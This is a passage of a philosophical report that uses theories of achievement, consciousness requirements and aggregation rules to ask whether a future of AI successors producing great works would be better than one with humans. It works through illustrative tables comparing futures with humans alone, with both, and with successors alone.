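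Hirji therefore defines achievement in terms of limits instead of effort. For her, an achievement is a process that ends in a product, that the agent brings about competently, and that tests the limit of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. These capacities plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability, and she would probably add the will. The limit is the agent's own, so playing a nursery tune is not an achievement for the violinist, but playing the caprice is, even if it feels easy. Poetic talent reaches its limit only in good poems, so the product matters in a way that Bradford denied. Judith achieved a lot in one respect and little in another, and Hirji does not try to combine these into a single verdict.

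Dunkle agrees that easy masterpieces are achievements, but he still defines difficulty by effort. On his *competition account*, a task is difficult if an average agent engaged in that kind of activity would have to work unusually hard to do it. He imagines Helga, a painter whose best and most original picture comes to her more easily than usual. He counts it as a great achievement because the average painter would have to struggle to match it.

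The account also handles pointless suffering well. A writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay will have to try harder, but Dunkle denies that this makes the essay a greater achievement, because other writers do not face the same obstacle. Arbitrary obstacles count when everybody faces them, as with the rules of baseball. It is less clear how the account applies to personal struggles. The jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers of his fretting hand. Dunkle thinks that the injury made learning to play again a greater achievement but did not do the same for Reinhardt's later music, though some people will think it did.

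### The three futures under each view

None of these philosophers ranks futures by how much achievement they contain. The application below and its figures are this report's own, and they assume that we can add up the achievements of different agents.

Suppose that a great work takes a human 10 units of effort and a successor 0.5. Humans alone then put in 100 × 10 = 1,000 units, humans and successors together 50 × 10 + 900 × 0.5 = 950, and successors alone 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. This reverses the ranking by products. The other views need their own figures. For complexity, suppose that every work has the structure of the 17-unit theorem. For limits, suppose that each work scores between 0 and 1 for how close it comes to the limit of its maker's ability, and that humans score 0.9 and successors 0.1. For competition, suppose that we judge every work by the 10 units of effort it would take an average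 human.

| What counts | Humans alone | Both together | Successors alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Products | 100 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Effort (Bradford) | 1,000 | 950 | 500 |
| Complexity (Hurka) | 1,700 | 16,150 | 17,000 |
| Closeness to one's limit (Hirji) | 90 | 135 | 100 |
| Competition (Dunkle) | 1,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The row for effort measures only essential value, but Bradford lets products add to overall value. If each work is also worth one unit as a product, the totals become 1,100, 1,900 and 1,500, and the shared future comes first. It stays first as long as a product is worth between about 0.06 and 9 units, so effort reverses the ranking only if products get almost no weight. A minimum threshold for effort would count against both futures with successors. If half a unit of effort is too little for an achievement, successors achieve nothing, and essential value falls to 500 in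 the shared future and to zero in the future of successors alone.

Valuing achievements for the effort they take also fits badly with a list of great works. If raising a family is an achievement, then the 100 works are a tiny part of what humans achieve, and the total should include billions of struggles that never make it into the history of mathematics. We could also raise the total by burning the libraries, since mathematicians would have to work very hard to rediscover everything. Bradford could reply as she does about washing clothes by hand, which she says would be an achievement, though we have more valuable ones to pursue. Mathematicians who put the same effort into new problems also get a new theorem.

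Complexity need not reverse the ranking, because a theorem may require the same lemmas whoever proves it. If successors proved deeper theorems, with one more layer of results beneath them, each theorem would be worth 49 units instead of 17, and successors would be even further ahead. Complexity counts against successors only if they skip the steps, because Hurka says a goal achieved without complex means might have just one unit of value. If successors saw each proof whole, without working towards it, the totals would be 1,700 for humans alone, 1,750 for both together and 1,000 for successors alone.

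The figures for Hirji's view depend on whether great works are challenging or trivial for successors. If successors also scored 0.9, the totals would be 90, 855 and 900, in the same order as the products. Hirji might object to using a single row, since she would judge creativity and will separately.

On the competition account, the result depends on who the competitors are. If they are the same in all three futures, equal works always count equally, and the order is the same as for products. If we compare humans with humans and successors with successors, the order is the same as for effort. (Both calculations ignore Dunkle's requirement that a task take more effort than the average for its kind, which equally great works could not all meet.) One of Dunkle's cases helps with the choice of competitors. If the sprinter Usain Bolt had broken his own record so often that everyone else gave up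 the 100 metres, it would eventually make sense to compare him only with his earlier self. Similarly, successors who had left us far behind would eventually stop earning credit for beating humans.

### Harder problems and built-in limits

Successors score badly for effort only because they find the work easy, and they could attempt harder things. If each of their works took one unit of effort, a future with only successors would score as well as one with only humans. If each took more than five units, half of what a human puts into a work, the successor-only future would also score higher than one shared by both.

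Harder problems help only if successors have effort to spare. If they can give only 500 units, the total is the same whether they put half a unit into each of 1,000 easy works or 10 units into each of 50 harder ones. But beings who find great mathematics easy presumably have plenty of effort in reserve. The effort would have to be real, and Dunkle takes Bradford to mean effort that the agent feels, so a successor with no experiences might score zero however hard its problems were.

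Successors could also give up their most efficient methods, as golfers do. A character in Suits's utopia could order houses by telepathy, but he builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. Similarly, a successor that liked a challenge might prove theorems without its fastest techniques.

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections give human lives a depth that perfect beings would lack. He grants that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, and that an obstacle may be worth overcoming only if one might fail. But he replies that designers could make artificial creatures imperfect too, so the value of struggle is no reason to keep humans in particular.

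Judith's case shows, though, that designers would have to choose the imperfections carefully. A problem at the edge of a mind's ability stretches that ability. But a bad memory, installed only to make mathematics harder, would exercise a successor's will while wasting its talent, as chores did to Judith. Limits also reduce output. A successor that needed as much effort as a human for each great work, and had no more to give, would produce no more than a human, so people who wanted successors for their works would have no reason to prefer it.

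### Good for the achiever, or simply good

Dunkle and Portmore treat achievement as something that makes the achiever's own life go better. In one of Portmore's examples, three people want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes he can get it by pressing a button on his television remote once, Bert by pressing one for an hour a day for a year, and Carl by doing the same with a stiffer button that gives him more aches and pains. Carl seems to have the most to gain from success. Portmore thinks this is because Carl has sacrificed the most and success redeems the sacrifice. On that view, a successor that sacrificed nothing to prove its theorems would miss out on one of the benefits of having proved them.

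In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker lists significant achievement as one element of a person's well-being, along with pleasure, friendship, important knowledge and autonomy. He also defends the concept of well-being against the charge that it is unimportant because we could say everything that matters just by talking about the items on the list.

Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, similarly argues that no special concept of what is "good for" someone adds anything to ethics that "simply good" cannot supply. "Good for" has many ordinary meanings. Regular oil changes are good for a car, and a tax cut may be good for the rich only in the sense that it gives them money. If your doctor told you that pleasure was good for you, you would probably assume that it lowered your blood pressure. In another sense, what is good for you is whatever is simply good and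 belongs to your life. Hurka accepts all these uses, but he thinks none expresses the distinctive kind of value that many theorists of well-being have in mind.

He then asks what that distinctive value would add. His example is about pleasure, but it works equally well with achievement. Two philosophers might agree that we should promote what is simply good. The first holds that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only achievement is good for individuals. The second holds that only achievement is simply good. Both end up promoting achievement, and it is hard to see what the first gains by adding the claim about individuals.

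An opponent could answer that the step matters when we decide whether to create successors. If achievements are only ever good for someone, then nobody misses out on the good of the successors' 1,000 works if the successors never exist. But this answer assumes that a good counts only if it makes someone's life better than it would otherwise have been. Hurka notes that we can state such a principle in terms of simple goodness, by comparing how good the person's life would be either way. People who believe in well-being can also reject the principle, as Shiller does when he asks us to create whoever would have the best lives. Nor does the principle favour humans, since it gives the future works of people whose existence depends on our choice no more weight than those of successors. Anyone who accepts it should deny the third premise, that more achievement makes an outcome better, rather than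 the second.

The second premise, that the value of an achievement does not depend on who the achiever is, may well be true of products. It is false of the doing if Bradford or Hirji is right, since the same proof can be a great achievement for one mind and a trivial one for another. But on their views, the value of the doing depends on how the work compares with the achiever's abilities, and being human is no advantage in itself. A human prodigy who saw the proof at a glance would get no more credit for effort than a successor who did the same, and a successor who struggled with it for ten years would get as much as a human team that did. Someone who wants to welcome successors can therefore amend the premise to say that the achiever matters only through how much the work tested their abilities. The remaining disagreement is over the fourth premise, and over whether successors would achieve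 more once we account for how easy they found it.

Perfectionism could still give humans a special place, because Bradford looks for capacities that are characteristic of human beings. If exercising the will is good only as part of human nature, a successor's effort lacks that value, however intense it is. But it is hard to see why only human nature should count. If it is good for any being to exercise the capacities characteristic of its own kind, successors might have a different perfection that doesn't involve effort, and making little effort would be no more a defect in them than being unable to photosynthesise is in us. If reason and will are instead good in any being that has them, humans get no special place for having had them first.

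Even Hurka allows that something can be good relative to one person and not another, in the sense that the first has more reason to care about it. Like the father at the school race, people could then care more about a human's proof than about an equally hard one by a successor, without believing that the human's proof is better.

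## Whether the work needs a conscious mind behind it or before it

A successor might produce great theorems, and even work hard for them, without being conscious. It would have no experiences, as a pocket calculator presumably has none. Many people suspect that its theorems would be worthless. They may think that a proof is worth having only if a conscious being appreciates it, or that it is a valuable achievement only if a conscious being produced it. An unconscious machine whose proofs delight human readers meets the first condition but not the second. A conscious being who writes a proof rarely lacks an audience altogether, since it is also the proof's first reader.

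### Beauty that no one will ever see

Henry Sidgwick, who taught Moore at Cambridge, thought that beauty and knowledge have value only if there are conscious beings to appreciate them. In a passage Moore quotes in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, Sidgwick says that, apart from the qualities of human beings, he could find nothing that seemed good on reflection "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. He added that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without a mind.

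Sidgwick acknowledged that there are people like the schoolteacher. An artist may not think about who will see his work, and someone may care more that knowledge grows than about which minds have it. But Sidgwick expected such people to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

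Moore replied by imagining two worlds. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable. He agreed that people to enjoy it would make it better still, but his argument required only that beauty add some value by itself.

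Moore's instructions are hard to follow. When we imagine a sunset, we picture how it looks from somewhere a person might stand, so we may be comparing two views when we think we are comparing two unseen worlds. The choice also requires no sacrifice, so even someone who believed that unseen beauty had almost no value would still choose the beautiful world.

Moore soon gave up most of this claim. In *Chapter VI* of *Principia*, he partly agreed with Sidgwick, granting that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he allowed elsewhere in *Principia* that beauty on its own may have no value at all, and by his *Ethics* (1912) he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

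Moore did not conclude from this that only the state of consciousness matters. According to his principle of *organic unities*, the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. Suppose that admiring a landscape is worth 5 units by itself and the landscape by itself is worth nothing. Admiring a landscape that really exists might still be worth 25. To support the principle, Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it an illusion, and judged that universe far worse than one in which the scenery and company were real. The teacher can similarly hold that theorems need readers without holding that mathematics is good only for the pleasure it gives. Sidgwick thought that a world without pleasure would have no value, and inferred that pleasure must be the only good. Moore pointed out that something can be necessary for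 any value without being the only thing that adds to it.

Moore also thought that a man could hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth and feel a suitable emotion, but miss the symphony's beauty if he noticed none of the relations between the notes. Similarly, people might check every line of a successor's proof, or trust a program that had checked it, and have no idea why the theorem was true. So if successors were unconscious, humans would have to understand their work as well as survive to read it.

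### The book of theorems

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* describes a book full of wondrous theorems, adrift in an empty universe. The example resembles Moore's beautiful world, but the paper reaches the opposite conclusion, which is easier to accept for mathematics than for scenery. Mathematical truths, such as the infinity of primes, hold in Moore's heap of filth too. If these truths are beautiful, every universe already contains all of that beauty, and the book adds only paper and ink. Mathematicians seem to add knowledge of the truths, and Sidgwick remarked that knowledge can exist only in minds.

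Somebody presumably wrote the book in the example, and if the author was conscious, a conscious mind has already enjoyed the theorems. A better test is a book that an unconscious machine printed in a universe that was never inhabited, and it is hard to see what would be lost if that book's pages were blank.

The essay says that it takes "someone" to make the book precious, and that this someone must be human, in the broad sense of a being with "people-y qualities". It gives two examples of things that probably or definitely lack these qualities: an art generator that turns descriptions into pictures by prediction, and a superintelligence that would strip-mine the Earth to build more computers for itself. If nothing in the art generator enjoys a picture, it can't be an audience for one. The superintelligence would be dangerous to live with, but it might be an excellent reader. A murderer who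 loves number theory can appreciate a proof as well as a saint can, so a reader doesn't need to be peaceful. The essay gives us good reason to want a reader who can enjoy the book, and a separate reason to be careful about whom we live with, but neither reason requires the reader to be human.

Sidgwick took the same step more carefully. He began with "some consciousness or feeling" and ended with the excellence of human existence, and he explained why he left out everyone else. He said that nobody thinks we ought to perfect animals for their own sake, that theologians recoil from the idea that we could add to the goodness of God, and that our influence on other non-human intelligences could not "at present" be a matter for scientific discussion. He also said that the existence of beings above the human could not be one of our practical ends, but the only such being he discussed was God. God's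 existence does not depend on us, while the existence of successors might depend on us entirely. Sidgwick therefore left successors out mostly because he had never had to consider them.

### Whether an unconscious system can achieve anything

Moore's view doesn't support the claim that a work needs a conscious maker. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he valued contemplating beauty but saw no separate value in creating it. He even thought the world would improve if we could exchange the best representational art for real objects of equal beauty, so a valley nobody made would be worth more than a masterly painting of it.

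Bradford's theory is more promising, because it requires an agent who acts competently and with effort. Bradford thinks competence requires justified true beliefs, which an unconscious machine could have if it can have beliefs at all. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals. If as-if beliefs are enough, a theorem-proving machine with an accurate model of where each lemma leads would be competent. The paper acknowledges that it is contentious whether AI systems really have mental states, and that human-sounding language can mislead us about them.

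Beliefs may be the wrong test of competence. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, discusses Bradford's example of Rudy, a good driver who thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford holds that Rudy would drive more competently if he knew how the engine worked. Von Kriegstein disagrees and adds the example of Ben, who knows everything about cars and roads but has never been in a car. Ben's knowledge alone doesn't make him a competent driver.

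Von Kriegstein proposes instead that competent agents act in ways that make success likely, and do so for that reason. Suppose Tony wants to save his friend Kyle's struggling business, and he orders ten thousand litres of beer from a brewery without knowing that Kyle owns it. The order saves the business, but Tony fails the second condition and has not achieved his goal, because he had no idea that he was pursuing it. An agent must either act in order to reach the goal or be aware that the action makes reaching it more likely. Von Kriegstein counts an agent as aware if she would realise, when asked, that she was making the goal more likely, even if she is not consciously thinking about it.

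A machine that searches for moves that raise its chance of success, and selects them for that reason, seems to come close to this. It would also come close to having intentions, if intentions are a matter of how goals and causes together guide what a system does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of this kind and applies it to AI systems. According to the paper, the definition assumes that we can understand a system's behaviour as the robustly optimal use of a causal model of its environment, and it is unclear how far language models fit this description. A system could fail to fit it because it plans badly, whether or not it is conscious.

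*Artificial achievements* (2023) uses as its case study AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It argues that the victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belongs to AlphaGo itself.

Effort is the feature of achievement that may require consciousness. Bradford treats effort as something that cannot be analysed further, but von Kriegstein complains in his review of her book that she sometimes writes as if it meant overcoming an inner resistance. He asks about people in a state of flow, who are so absorbed in a task that they work enormously hard without having to force themselves. If effort had to feel like a struggle, a mathematician who lost herself in a problem for a week would have made none. Once we drop that requirement, perhaps effort need not feel like anything, and we could measure it by how much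 of its capacity an agent commits to a task. That measure seems too generous, because hardly anyone thinks that a computer running at full load is trying hard. The mathematician doesn't feel strain, but she does feel absorbed, and our willingness to say that she is working hard may depend on that.

Even if AlphaGo did achieve something, its achievement may have had no value. *Artificial achievements* raises this possibility because Bradford bases the value of achievement on distinctively human capacities. If a capacity such as the will is instead good in any being that has it, we need to know whether an unconscious system has a will or only behaves as if it did. Someone who values the doing can say that exercising the will is good because of what it is like to will something. On this view, behaving as if one had a will is no more valuable than a plant behaving as if it were thirsty when it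 turns its roots towards water. This is an intuition more than an argument, but Bradford's claim that the will is worth exercising also rests largely on intuition, and we formed that intuition by thinking about conscious people.

### A society with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a civilisation might keep its abilities but lose the conscious minds that make and appreciate its work. Some people copy their minds into computers and compete for work. To save effort, they outsource more and more of their thinking, renting arithmetic from one firm and language from another, and eventually paying for a specialist module to make their personal decisions. More efficient competitors drive out those who prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans. In the end there may be no place for anything like a human mind. Structures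 far cleverer than any that exist today might run a rich and inventive economy with no conscious being in it. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society".

He thinks the loss is that the machines replacing humans would not be conscious or have welfare that matters, so all the wealth and technology would benefit nobody. In support, he points out that we already deal with complex things that have no experiences. We close down companies that serve nobody, and nobody mourns erased computer code. He doesn't think the replacement itself is the loss, since whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference.

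These comparisons make it plausible that nothing in the uninhabited society has interests that we should protect. They show less about its works, because a company can have no welfare and still produce a great film. The film has human makers and viewers, and the uninhabited society would have neither. But to conclude that the society's mathematics is worthless, we need a further premise, either Sidgwick's view about audiences or the view that nothing is good unless it is good for someone.

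The second view leads back to the question of whether only conscious beings can benefit. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that we should not assume without a compelling reason that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, and calls insisting on it "consciousist". Lee (2024), in *Consciousness makes things matter*, argues instead that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off, and responds to the objection that plants have interests without experiences. The related view that moral standing requires consciousness is still common, but Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, observes that a growing number of people seem to reject it. If Bradford is right, Bostrom's society might contain beings that can benefit, for example by proving a theorem.

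People who want to exclude unconscious beings should be careful how they do it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, sets out three defences that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguished in 2025:

- Only what affects a being's experience can be good or bad for it. This excludes the machine, but it also means that a mathematician gains nothing from having proved a theorem beyond what she feels, so that a convincing illusion of success would be as good for her. Anyone who values achievement will find this too high a price.
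- Each thing that can be good for a being requires consciousness. The defender then has to show this for achievement in particular, and AlphaGo makes that difficult.
- Some of these goods do not require consciousness, but only a conscious being can be better or worse off for having them. This would let a defender count AlphaGo's victory as an achievement and still deny that it was good for AlphaGo.

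The third defence suits lovers of achievement best, since it excludes the machine without changing what achievement is worth to a person.

### What Alexander asks of a successor

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander names consciousness as the first of three considerations that would make him more or less willing to accept AI successors. He finds the idea fuzzy and mystical-sounding, but thinks it would be a loss, and maybe a total one, if consciousness disappeared permanently from the universe.

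The second is that there should clearly be many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a single model are already running, but Alexander suspects that a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. For Sidgwick's purposes one reader would be enough, since a solitary mind could understand and enjoy every theorem. But a lone successor would have no one to admire, argue with or surprise, and Moore, who prized affection between people, thought two admirable people much better than one.

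It may be hard to say how many individuals there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for the actions of AI agents, identifies agents by their goal-directed behaviour. It expressly avoids claiming that it feels like anything to an AI to have a goal thwarted. A court could therefore count agents in a workable way and still not know how many minds there were, if any.

Alexander's third consideration is that art, philosophy and curiosity should survive in an AI "ruthlessly optimized for a specific goal". Bostrom's second scenario shows why consciousness alone would not guarantee this. His workers are conscious and able to read the book of theorems, but they would never have time to, because competition has left them with only repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

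If art comes from showing off, it might survive wherever showing off still helped artists compete, as a fine tail helps a peacock attract a mate. Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. Advanced minds might reproduce without sex, which drives many displays in nature. They might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as lenders now look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches. And some displays have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest had great quantities of wealth publicly destroyed. Still, Bostrom notes that beings who care about more than efficiency could lose ground to competitors without dying out. Their share of the population might steadily shrink while their numbers stayed the same, and their numbers would matter to anyone counting great works.

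### If we cannot tell whether successors are conscious

Nobody knows whether successors would be conscious. Alexander describes a lucky possibility, in which anything intelligent enough to outcompete us is at least as conscious as we are, and an unlucky one, in which few useful ways of processing information involve consciousness. He adds that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, because brain waves might matter only in brains. Shiller argues that artificial parts could do the work of neurons, but this supports at most the claim that machines that copy how a brain works could be conscious. A successor built to prove theorems might work quite differently.

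A successor's works would not settle whether it is conscious either. If an unconscious system can be competent, have goals and beat a Go champion, then none of these is good evidence of consciousness.

The two requirements have different consequences for the three futures if successors are unconscious. Suppose people can understand and enjoy all human works and half of the successors' works, and that a work counts fully if it meets the requirement in question.

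| Requirement | Humans alone | Both together | Successors alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 950 | 1,000 |
| A conscious audience | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| A conscious maker | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Someone who only wants great works to have a conscious audience should welcome unconscious successors, as long as people are there to enjoy what they produce. But anyone who wants the makers to be conscious should prefer humans alone, because successors take up resources that people could have used to make another 50 works.

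Suppose that successors are conscious with probability *p*, and weight the works by that probability. If works need conscious makers, the expected number of works that count is 1,000*p* with successors alone and 50 + 900*p* with both together. The shared future is then better than successors alone if *p* is below one half, and better than humans alone if *p* is above about 6 per cent. If works need only a conscious audience, the shared future scores 500 + 450*p*, which beats successors alone unless *p* is above about 91 per cent. So someone who cares only about great works could have a strong reason to keep humans around, because we are the only readers of mathematics that we know to be conscious.

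But this is a reason to keep humans in case successors are not conscious, and it weakens as that doubt shrinks. If the teacher became certain that successors were conscious, the bottom two rows of the table would match the first, and successors alone would again have the highest total. She might add Alexander's other conditions and imagine many separate successors who argue about philosophy, make music and enjoy reading one another's proofs. Their universe would not be empty in Bostrom's sense, and conscious minds would both make and appreciate their works. If she still wanted some of those minds to be human, she would need a reason unrelated to consciousness.

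## How achievements add up across different agents

One such reason might be how the works of different agents combine. The third premise, that more and greater achievements make an outcome better, ranks the outcome with successors alone higher only if we can compare their 1,000 works with a mixture of 900 by successors and 50 by humans. That comparison requires a rule of *aggregation*, which determines the value of the whole from the values of many separate things. To see what difference the rule makes, suppose that successors are conscious and, unless stated otherwise, that all great works are equally great.

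Under simple addition, a work's value doesn't depend on how many others there are, so the future with only successors wins by 1,000 to 950. The rule is attractive because a theorem doesn't seem to lose value when somebody composes a symphony. But it lets quantity make up for quality. If solving a crossword is worth a millionth as much as proving a great theorem, a million and one solved crosswords are worth more than the theorem, and enough of them are worth more than all of mathematics. This problem doesn't show up in the table of three futures because the table counts only great works.

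Adding up achievements also requires a common scale. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, points out that anyone who wants society to maximise excellence in art, science and culture must rank different kinds of achievement and sum their values. He thinks that a rough scale would do, and that we can often tell that one person's work is better than another's, at least within a particular style or tradition. But a successor's music might belong to no tradition we know, and then it would be unclear how many of its pieces would be worth one of Bach's.

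### Counting only the greatest

Rawls's example of extreme perfectionism is Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote in *Schopenhauer as Educator* that mankind must work continually to produce great individuals. In the translation Rawls uses, our lives have most value when we live for "the rarest and most valuable specimens". Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, calls the rule behind this *maximax*. Under this rule, a society is exactly as good as its few best members. Hurka finds the rule disturbing but tempting for excellence, though not for happiness. Nobody thinks a society should concentrate on making its happiest members even happier, but it isn't absurd to prefer a culture with one Bach to a culture with a thousand competent organists.

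The rule doesn't depend on the best achievers being born with more ability. Rowthorn (2017), in *Nietzsche's cultural elitism*, imagines a million equally able people with a million pounds between them. Giving ten of them £100,000 each would probably produce more greatness than giving everybody a pound, even if the ten were chosen at random.

If we apply maximax to works, the three futures tie, because their best works are equally great. If successors' best work surpasses ours, as their enthusiasts expect, humans alone come last. But the shared future still ties with successors alone, provided that its successors reach the same peak. Keeping humans would lower that peak only if the greatest work needed the resources they live on, and in that case maximax would give up every human being for a slightly better masterpiece. Hurka also describes a version that compares the best works first, then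 the next best, and so on. On that version successors alone win, because the first 950 works tie and they have 50 more.

Whether Nietzsche held any such view is disputed. Rowthorn reports that Stanley Cavell and James Conant read him as an egalitarian. They prefer the translation "exemplars" to "specimens", since a specimen may belong to a kind quite unlike ours, while an exemplar has cultivated abilities that we all share and so can be a model for us. A successor with few of our abilities would make a poor exemplar. Hurka replies that Conant omits about a page from the middle of the passage, where Nietzsche draws his lesson from animals and plants and uses the same German word for ordinary members of their species. *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, a 2018 article, argues that the texts do not support Hurka's reading either.

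Rowthorn himself reads Nietzsche as an elitist who relies on lesser talents to volunteer their help. They find significance in helping a genius, as Nietzsche's friend Heinrich Köselitz helped him. The schoolteacher might likewise be happy to help a successor, if it had any use for her, but her willingness to help would not be a reason for her to disappear.

Rawls rejects the pursuit of excellence as a principle of justice. He thinks that if people chose principles for their society without knowing their place in it or their ideals, they would not risk their freedom for a standard of excellence they might not share. He doesn't deny that some works are far better than others, so his argument doesn't challenge the third premise, which is about which outcome is better rather than what a state may impose. In Rawls's just society, lovers of science could choose to make way for successors, but the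 government could not force anyone else to do so.

### When further works count for less

Many of us think that adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many, even apart from the effects on those already alive. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) sets out principles that capture this thought. A parallel rule for achievement would give the hundredth great work less value than the first. Rawls, however, sees little reason to expect that resources given to highly talented people will add less and less to the total, and thinks their contribution might even grow. Mathematics offers some support for his view, because a deep theorem often makes others possible.

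Suppose anyway that the value of a future is the square root of its number of works. A future with humans alone is then worth 10, one with both about 30.8, and one with successors alone about 31.6. The order is the same as before, as it must be under any rule on which each further work adds value. But the gap between the last two futures shrinks from 5 per cent of the value of successors alone to about 2.5 per cent, so the other goods of human life can more easily outweigh the works lost by keeping people.

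This effect depends on how many works there are to begin with. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many non-additive rules come to agree with some additive rule when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) find in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that two leading theories of diminishing value are nearly the same as simple addition, given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well they live.

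The same thing happens with works. If no great works exist beforehand, each of the last 50 adds about two thirds as much as each of the 850 that separate humans alone from the shared future. If the universe already contains 10,000 great works, whether made by past humans or distant aliens, each of the last 50 adds about 98 per cent as much. The curve is then so nearly straight that simply adding up the works gives almost the same result.

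A more radical rule would judge achievements by their average quality. Hurka notes that people often judge artistic and sporting careers in something like this way, and think them better for ending soon after their peak. But in a future that humans share with successors, this rule implies that if human works were slightly less great than the successors' works, the world would be better without them, even if making them used no resources. That is hard to believe, just as it is hard to believe that adding a good minor poem to a library makes the library worse.

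Hurka's compromise was meant to improve on both adding and averaging, but Hudson, in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, argued that it improves on neither. Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replied that some compromises escape Hudson's objections about the mere addition of people with good lives. Hurka's own version may still count against adding happy humans, even when adding them requires no sacrifice. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, observes that this would happen once there were enough blissful AIs, because the humans would lower the average.

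### Counting each group separately

Hong has a rule that does put the shared future first. He starts from Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being so efficient at turning resources into well-being that we would maximise the total by giving it everything. Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing one human with ten of these AIs raises both total and average well-being. Each further replacement does the same, so the population with no humans is the best by both measures.

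More complicated theories mostly give the same result. *Prioritarianism* gives a benefit less weight the better off its recipient is. On a typical version, each life adds the square root of its well-being to the total. A human with a well-being of 1 then adds 1, while the ten AIs add 10 each, or 100 together.

In his abstract, Hong claims that every existing *welfarist* theory, on which only well-being makes outcomes good, implies that we should give everything to the AI if we ought always to bring about the best outcome. In the body of the paper he says "almost all". The exceptions are strong *person-affecting* views, on which one outcome can be better than another only if some individual is better off in it. On these views, nobody becomes better off by coming into existence, so the exchange does not make the outcome better. It does not make the outcome worse either, because populations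 with different members cannot be compared on these views.

Hong proposes applying prioritarianism to groups. We add up the well-being within each group, apply a function that flattens as it rises, such as the square root, to each total, and then add the results. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 unit each and leave no bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would choose the reserve. The value of biodiversity could explain this, but Hong thinks fairness between groups also explains why we might favour a job candidate from a historically marginalised group over an equally well-off rival.

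Under the square-root function, humans get about 0.1 per cent of all resources if AIs are 1,000 times as efficient, and about 0.01 per cent if AIs are 10,000 times as efficient. A logarithm flattens out faster, so each group gets about half. Hong's arguments do not settle which function is right, so the theory could give humanity half of all resources or almost none. Under the square root, with AIs 1,000 times as efficient, the best division is only about 0.05 per cent better than giving the AIs everything.

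Hong applies the theory to well-being and doesn't extend it to achievement, but we can see what would happen if great works replaced well-being in his formula.

| Rule | Humans alone | Both together | Successors alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple total | 100 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Greatest single work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of the total | 10 | 30.8 | 31.6 |
| Square root for each group, then added | 10 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

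The shared future scores highest on the last rule because √50 + √900 is about 37.1. At that point, one more human work adds as much as about four more by successors. Human works count for more here because there are fewer of them, not because human authorship has special merit. If humans had made the 900 and successors the 50, a successor's work would count for more.

However, much of Hong's motivation doesn't carry over to the extension. People can have a fair claim to a share of well-being, but it is less clear that a group has a claim to a share of the world's great works. For example, it isn't unfair to Belgians if Austria has more symphonies. Variety would be a better defense of the last row than fairness.

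### The price of counting by group

Hong accepts that his theory's results depend on how we draw the groups. If each individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AIs form a single group, the AIs get everything again. He suggests drawing groups that help explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from AIs, but he offers no complete theory. Works can be grouped in even more ways. If we sorted them by subject instead of by maker, and successors worked in every field, humans would add no group of their own and a future with only successors would rank first.

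A formula that rewards having several groups also seems to reward creating them. Hong imagines a society that raises its score by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To prevent this, he holds that we cannot compare populations that contain different groups. He admits that the oppression would then not count as making things worse either. His view also implies that a future with only humans is neither better nor worse than one with both humans and successors. Hong welcomes this result for well-being because it gives us no reason to create successors. But it is hard to accept for achievement, since the 850 extra works in the shared future would not make it better than the human-only one.

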